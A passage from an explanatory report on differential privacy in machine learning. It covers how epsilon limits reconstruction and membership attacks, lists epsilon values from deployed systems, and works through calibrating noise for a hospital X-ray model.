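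The limit is zero at an epsilon of 64, but an attacker may still be unable to rebuild the face. Each image consists of 12,288 numbers, and 33 bits are far too few to describe it accurately. The limit falls to zero because the method divides each image into blocks of at most 32 numbers and assumes that all the revealed bits could help with every block at once. Bourne and Allison identify this assumption as the main reason their limit is loose.

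Their attacks reconstructed images much less accurately than the limit allows. They adapted the attack of Hayes and colleagues to a simple model whose gradient is the image itself, which makes reconstruction as easy as possible. The attacker had 44,000 other faces and guessed a weighted average of those that best fitted the noisy gradients. When training could reveal 8 bits, the pixel error was 0.77 to 0.84, against a limit of 0.37. At 72 bits, more than twice the leakage at an epsilon of 64, the error was still 0.71 to 0.73. Averaging other people's faces limits how closely the attack can match the target, so a better attack might reconstruct the image more accurately from the same information.

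DP-SGD also does not reveal the bits that are most useful for rebuilding an image. Bourne and Allison designed a release that uses its bits to identify the closest match in a fixed set of typical pictures. On MNIST, 8 bits used this way reduced the error to 0.69, while 8 bits from DP-SGD reduced it only to between 0.85 and 0.92.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that medical imaging models with much larger privacy budgets than usual can keep almost all their accuracy and still resist reconstruction. Together with the CelebA results, this suggests that a hospital that only needs to prevent attackers from reconstructing its images could often use an epsilon well above 10.

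### What an attacker can still learn

Membership is a single yes-or-no fact, so the threshold for inferring it is much lower than the threshold for reconstructing an image. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues put the membership threshold at a $\rho$ of about 1, which an epsilon of 8 already reaches. Hayes and colleagues suggest that revealing membership may be acceptable for social networks, where people's participation is usually public and only their photos and messages are private. It would not be acceptable for a hospital that trained only on patients from its tuberculosis clinic, because membership would reveal that a person had been treated there.

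Single attributes are similarly exposed. At an epsilon of 8, an attacker who wants one normally distributed measurement, such as a hormone level, can remove up to 88% of the squared error, according to the formula $e^{-2\rho/d}$ with $d = 1$. The limit for an image of 3,072 independent numbers is 0.07%. The attacker may also know most of the record already. Someone who has a patient's X-ray and lacks only the diagnosis needs to infer only a yes-or-no answer, however many pixels the X-ray contains.

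The limits on error also apply to the average over many records. In Bourne and Allison's experiments, the attack's error on individual images was sometimes below the limit. When training could reveal 2.9 bits, this happened for between 1% and 11% of targets, depending on the dataset and the measure of error.

An average over all the pixels of one image can also hide a serious leak. If a patient's identification number is printed in the corner of an X-ray, an attacker could recover it with hardly any change in the error for the whole image. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a photograph of a car, where the attacker may want only the four digits on the licence plate. A hospital could use Bourne and Allison's method to calculate a separate limit for the corner of the X-ray, and should expect much less protection there than for the whole image.

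## How should epsilon be chosen and reported?

Most organisations choose epsilon by convention, and the values they publish range from below 1 to above 30. A sounder method is to decide how often an attacker may succeed, and against whom, and then calculate the noise needed to enforce that limit. Either way, readers can learn little from epsilon unless they also know delta, the protected unit and the period it covers.

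### Values in use

Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* collects the published settings of deployed systems, most of which release statistics rather than trained models. The table shows some of these systems, plus VaultGemma. A delta of 0 means pure DP.

| System | Epsilon | Delta | Protected unit and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, since February 2023 | 0.72 | $10^{-5}$ | One user, one day |
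| VaultGemma | At most 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Microsoft's suggested replies in Office | 4 | Below $10^{-7}$ | Not stated |
| Next-word models for Google's Gboard keyboard | 0.69 to 10.61 | $10^{-5}$ | One device (Spanish model) |
| Israel's register of births, 2014 | 9.98 | 0 | One birth of a single baby |
| Records of human trafficking victims | 12 | $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | One victim |
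| 2020 US Census, redistricting data | About 13.6 | $10^{-5}$ | One person |
| New words typed on Apple devices | 16 | 0 | One user, one day |
| LinkedIn's audience statistics | 34.9 | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | One user, one month, one analyst |

The Census Bureau does its privacy accounting in zCDP, so its epsilon depends on the delta a reader picks. The redistricting data have a $\rho$ of 2.63. For the same noise, the standard conversion gives an epsilon of 13.6 at a delta of $10^{-5}$ and 18.19 at $10^{-10}$. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 18.19 as the production value.

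The bureau published five other sets of tables from the same census, with $\rho$ between 2.5 and 19.8. All six values add up to about 55, so a person whose record affects every release has an epsilon of about 106 at a delta of $10^{-5}$. No single entry in a list of deployments would show this combined epsilon.

Epsilons that cover different periods are just as hard to compare. Apple's epsilon of 16 covers one day, so under basic composition a user who sends data on 30 days has a total epsilon of 480. Desfontaines compares an epsilon of 0.2 per user per day with one of 3 per user per month. The daily guarantee protects any single day much better, but it adds up to 6 over a 30-day month, so the monthly guarantee protects the whole month better.

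Epsilon also depends on whom the user has to trust. Google's system for collecting new words from Gboard has an epsilon of 10 if the attacker can see what each phone sends, but 0.32 (at a delta of $10^{-10}$) if the attacker sees only the combined result. Both values apply to a single word, although a user may contribute 60 words in 60 days.

Some published values of epsilon are wrong. A project that shared data from home electricity meters reported an epsilon of 0.843 because it multiplied the original epsilon of 6.8 by the sampling rate of 0.124. The correct formula for random sampling gives 4.72. Other organisations publish too little for readers to check their values. Google describes the epsilon for a text-selection model on Android only as "in the hundreds" and does not state the protected unit. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) finds that epsilons span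 a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings.

### Three tiers for machine learning

In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide to private training, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) sort models into three tiers and advise trainers to aim for the lowest epsilon they can manage.

An epsilon of at most 1 gives a strong guarantee by definition alone, since one person's data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely (ignoring delta). But at this level, large models often lose too much accuracy to be useful.

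The guide by Ponomareva and colleagues calls an epsilon of at most 10 a reasonable guarantee. Their reasons are mostly practical: many trainers already aim for this range, and complex models can still be accurate enough within it. They concede that the protection is not particularly strong, since at an epsilon of 10 one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 22,026. They expect better accounting to show that the true guarantees are stronger, because the usual proof assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model.

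Later audits have weakened that argument. Annamalai and De Cristofaro came fairly close to the proven epsilon using only the final model, although they chose starting weights that helped the attack. A proof that covers all starting weights therefore couldn't lower epsilon by much, but a tighter proof for ordinary starting weights is still possible.

When epsilon is above 10, the guarantee is weak or non-existent, and Ponomareva and colleagues want additional measures before anyone releases the model, such as a privacy audit, tests against known attacks, or removing sensitive data before training. They still prefer a very large epsilon to no DP, because it lets the trainer measure improvements and because DP at such values has blocked some attacks. In one experiment, an epsilon of 320 made extracting training text from large language models 15 times less successful. They add that this evidence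 concerns attackers who want to recover a whole record, and is less reassuring about membership inference.

The middle tier covers a very broad range of risk. With Gaussian noise and a delta of $10^{-5}$, when a record is equally likely to be a member or not, the best membership attack is 55% accurate at an epsilon of 1 and 84% accurate at 10.

The tiers also assume that epsilon covers everything one person contributed. Most of the image experiments described earlier instead protect each image separately. If a hospital uses Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 8 per X-ray, a patient with two X-rays has an epsilon of about 19 at the same delta. That patient is in the weakest tier, even though the hospital could truthfully report an epsilon of 8.

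### Judging someone else's claim

A hospital that buys software for differentially private training has to judge the vendor's guarantee without having done the analysis itself. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST Special Publication 800-226, is official US guidance for this situation. It arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working systems. Such mistakes do occur in practice, as Cebere, Erb and colleagues showed by finding 13 privacy violations in open-source libraries.

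NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. DP cannot support such a promise at any useful epsilon, because it only limits how much a person's data can change the probabilities of different outputs. A buyer should ask for a limit on a specific attack instead.

Buyers will find little agreement on what that limit should be. OpenDP, which runs a public registry of deployments, notes that there are few guidelines for balancing privacy against accuracy and that the right balance often depends on context.

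### Is a very large epsilon worth having?

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call private training is just ordinary noise addition. An epsilon of 8 permits as much leakage as a survey in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 99.97% of the time. This guarantee is too weak to explain why attacks fail, so any protection must come from the noise itself, and only experiments can measure it. Statisticians have added noise to data for about 40 years, and critics have long complained that it gives poor privacy for the accuracy lost.

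The *Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework* quotes Dwork and colleagues' warning that reasoning about what DP means "becomes unsound when ε is large". It also raises the concern that organisations will use the DP label to suggest protection they do not provide.

If only experiments can settle the matter, DP should be compared with other defences. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network without protection, and their attack on it had an advantage of 0.642. When they added dropout and a penalty on large weights, two standard methods against overfitting, the advantage fell to 0.099 and accuracy on new images rose from 67.4% to 71.8%. DP-SGD reduced the advantage by a similar amount at every epsilon they tried, up to a target of 1,000, but its networks were less accurate than those with a moderate amount of dropout or weight penalty.

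Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, objects to where such comparisons place the burden of proof. People tend to trust a defence without a guarantee until someone breaks it, and breaking each defence may require a new attack that few researchers have reason to develop. Even a successful attack may not discredit a defence. InstaHide's developers continued to promote it after researchers fully reconstructed data it had protected. A DP guarantee covers future attacks and still holds, with a larger epsilon, when a trainer reuses the data. Older methods such as k-anonymity, which makes each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others, can fail when applied twice to the same data.

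One could argue, following Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, that a guarantee permitting 99.97% attack accuracy rules out almost no future attacks, so the trainer must rely on tests whichever defence they choose.

Cyffers answers that a large epsilon can still be meaningful when there are many possible secrets. Suppose a phone reports its owner's favourite emoji from a set of 3,790 by sending either the true one or a random wrong one. At an epsilon of about 9.3, it sends the true emoji 75% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, it would send the true answer that often at an epsilon of just 1.1. Having many possible secrets also protects detailed images at large epsilons, but it does nothing to hide membership.

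How useful the guarantee is depends on epsilon. At an epsilon of 8, Gaussian noise limits the attacker to about 80% accuracy rather than 99.97%, while dropout and weight penalties guarantee no such limit. At an epsilon of 100, $\mu$ is above 10, and an almost perfect membership attack is possible even with Gaussian noise. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues are right that only tests can provide evidence of privacy at that level.

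However, their tests used older attacks and measured success over groups of records. In Aerni and colleagues' stricter test on canaries, DP-SGD with an epsilon in the thousands beat five defences that offer no privacy guarantee. The five did not include dropout or weight penalties, so nobody has yet made the most relevant comparison.

Cyffers argues that a trainer who gets a large epsilon should first check that the accounting is tight, then look for a better algorithm. If neither helps, Cyffers accepts DP training with a large epsilon as long as the trainer does not claim full privacy. For some tasks, even this is inappropriate. A model that predicts which adverts a person will click cannot also keep those clicks secret, so describing it as private would be "privacy-washing".

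### Starting from a tolerated attack

*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* sets the noise from the highest acceptable TPR at a given FPR instead of from epsilon. A program computes the whole trade-off curve for a trial amount of noise, checks it against this target, and adjusts the noise until it finds the smallest amount that meets the target. The search takes about a minute for a training run of 10,000 steps.

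A rough version needs only a calculator. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 X-rays, one per patient, and wants no attack with a 1% false positive rate to detect more than 5% of its patients. If the trade-off curve is Gaussian, the largest $\mu$ it can allow is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -1.645 + 2.326 \approx 0.68.$$

The hospital trains for 2,000 steps with an average batch of 16,384 X-rays, the settings that De and colleagues used for their most accurate CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch. The sampling rate $q$ is therefore 0.328. Rearranging the approximation $\mu \approx q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ gives the noise:

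$$\sigma \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\mu} = \frac{0.328 \times 44.7}{0.68} \approx 21.5.$$

This is about 2.3 times the noise that De and colleagues used for an epsilon of 8, and it would give the hospital an epsilon of about 2.8 at a delta of $10^{-5}$. The extra protection could reduce accuracy considerably. De and colleagues lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy when they lowered epsilon from 8 to 4, and about 16 when they lowered it to 2. The formula is approximate, so the hospital should confirm the result with an exact privacy accountant before training.

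The chosen noise also limits attacks at other false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 27% | 2.7 |

Whether 5% is a sensible target depends on how much an accusation of membership could harm a patient. A positive answer from an attack that just reaches the limit multiplies the odds of membership by five, so an attacker who already thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient attended the clinic would raise that estimate to 36%. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration* gives no rule for choosing the target, and leaves open whether a conventional scientific threshold such as a 5% false positive rate would satisfy data protection law.

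The target also has to cover the right unit, which here is the patient. If patients had up to four X-rays each, the hospital would need four times as much noise, a $\sigma$ of about 86, to keep the same limit for every patient. Training a new model on the same patients every quarter for a year would double $\mu$ to 1.36, and an attacker who combined all four models could then detect up to 17% of patients at a 1% false positive rate.

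If the hospital had relied on epsilon and delta alone, it would have needed an epsilon of about 1.6 and a $\sigma$ of about 35 to guarantee the same 5% limit. Calculating from the curve lets it add about 40% less noise. In one of the paper's experiments, a similar reduction made a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews 18.3 percentage points more accurate. The smaller $\sigma$ does give less protection, because the true limit at a $\sigma$ of 35 would have been stricter than the 5% the hospital calculated.

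Choosing the noise to limit an attack's advantage instead of its TPR can reduce the noise by a factor of up to 3.5, but it is riskier because it limits attacks with few false positives less tightly. With a target advantage of 0.5, the highest TPR at a 10% false positive rate could be about 30 percentage points higher than under the usual method. This is the worst case over all algorithms, and the increase is much smaller with Gaussian noise.

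### Limits for one named threat

Sometimes membership is not secret. Everyone is supposed to take part in a census, for instance, but people may want to hide their age or race. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) calculate separate limits for membership inference and for attribute inference, where the attacker knows the rest of a record and wants one missing value.

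They measure how much the model improves the attacker's guess, as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{P(\text{correct with the model}) - P(\text{correct without it})}{1 - P(\text{correct without it})}.$$

If an attacker can guess whether a patient smokes with 60% accuracy before seeing the model and 70% after, the advantage is the gain of 0.1 divided by the largest possible gain of 0.4, or 0.25. "Bayes security" is one minus the highest advantage that any prior allows, so a score of 1 means the model reveals nothing.

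An earlier theorem shows that the advantage is always highest when the attacker has to choose between two equally likely values, so the trainer only needs to consider the two values that are easiest to tell apart. The trainer then has to measure how much the noisy gradients differ between those values. This is hard to do exactly because the target's record may or may not enter the batch at each step, which gives $2^T$ possible patterns over $T$ steps. Cherubin and colleagues approximate the mixture over all these patterns with a single Gaussian. The error shrinks as the noise grows, and the resulting formula is orders of magnitude faster to compute than earlier numerical methods.

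They found that DP-SGD protects attributes much better than membership. This makes sense because two versions of a record that differ only in whether the patient smokes usually produce similar gradients. A trainer who needs to protect only attributes can therefore add less noise and get a more accurate model. The tuberculosis clinic can't do this because it also has to hide membership.

The limits assume that the attacker sees every intermediate model. Cherubin and colleagues tried and failed to find tighter limits for an attacker who sees only the final weights.

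### Epsilon, μ or the whole curve?

Gomez and colleagues want trainers to report $\mu$ instead of epsilon at a fixed delta, mainly because comparing epsilons at different deltas can mislead. Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of $10^{-9}$ has a $\mu$ of 1.26. With an epsilon of 6 at a delta of $10^{-5}$, it has a $\mu$ of 1.31, so the setting with the larger epsilon is more private. Trainers usually set delta based on dataset size, so such mismatches are likely.

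To find $\mu$, the trainer computes the exact trade-off curve with standard software and picks the smallest $\mu$ whose Gaussian curve never understates the risk. The trainer can measure the gap between the two curves, which Gomez and colleagues call regret. If regret is below 0.01, reporting $\mu$ overstates the attacker's greatest advantage by at most two percentage points. For De and colleagues' network with an epsilon of 8, regret was about 0.001 for $\mu$ and 0.217 for epsilon and delta.

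The method also works for some systems outside machine learning. Gomez and colleagues calculate a $\mu$ of 2.702 for the algorithm behind the 2020 US Census, based on the privacy budget that the Census Bureau published in August 2022. If a record is equally likely to be in the data or not, this $\mu$ allows a membership attack with 91% accuracy.

Some algorithms do not fit a Gaussian curve, and for others nobody has worked out the curve. For both, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of points on the curve, together with epsilon and delta.

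Cyffers prefers epsilon and delta as the common format because researchers can convert Gaussian DP, Rényi DP and most other versions into it, and argues that a slightly loose conversion does little harm because only the order of magnitude of epsilon matters. That is reasonable for a rough comparison, but a reader can calculate epsilon from $\mu$ for any delta, whereas a single pair of epsilon and delta does not guarantee any finite $\mu$. Reporting $\mu$ alongside epsilon and delta has no downside for the trainer.

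### What a complete claim must state

Model trainers should report the accounting method along with epsilon, because different methods can give different values for the same training run. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of one pass through a million records in batches of 5,000, with a noise multiplier of 1. At a delta of $10^{-6}$, Rényi accounting gives an epsilon of 1.2, while a newer numerical method gives 0.59. Trainers should also say whether their code samples batches the way the accounting assumes.

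The table shows how the hospital in the worked example could describe its model. Most of the items come from the checklist by Ponomareva and colleagues, but this report adds the limits on reuse and attack success.

| Item | The hospital's statement |
|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The hospital, which holds the original X-rays and adds the noise |
| Protected unit | Everything from one patient (one X-ray each), including the label |
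| Adjacent datasets | Adding or removing one patient |
| Output covered | Every intermediate model, although the hospital publishes only the last |
| Uses of the data covered | One training run, but not the trial runs used to choose the settings |
| Period and reuse | One release; a second model with the same settings would raise $\mu$ to 0.96 |
| Formal guarantee | $\mu$ of 0.68, or an epsilon of 2.8 at a delta of $10^{-5}$ |
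| Limit on attacks | At most 5% of patients detected at a 1% false positive rate |
| Accounting | Name and version of the software, noise, sampling rate and number of steps |
| Sampling | Each X-ray enters each batch independently, as the accounting assumes |
| Evidence | Public training code, and the results of any audit with the attacker's powers stated |
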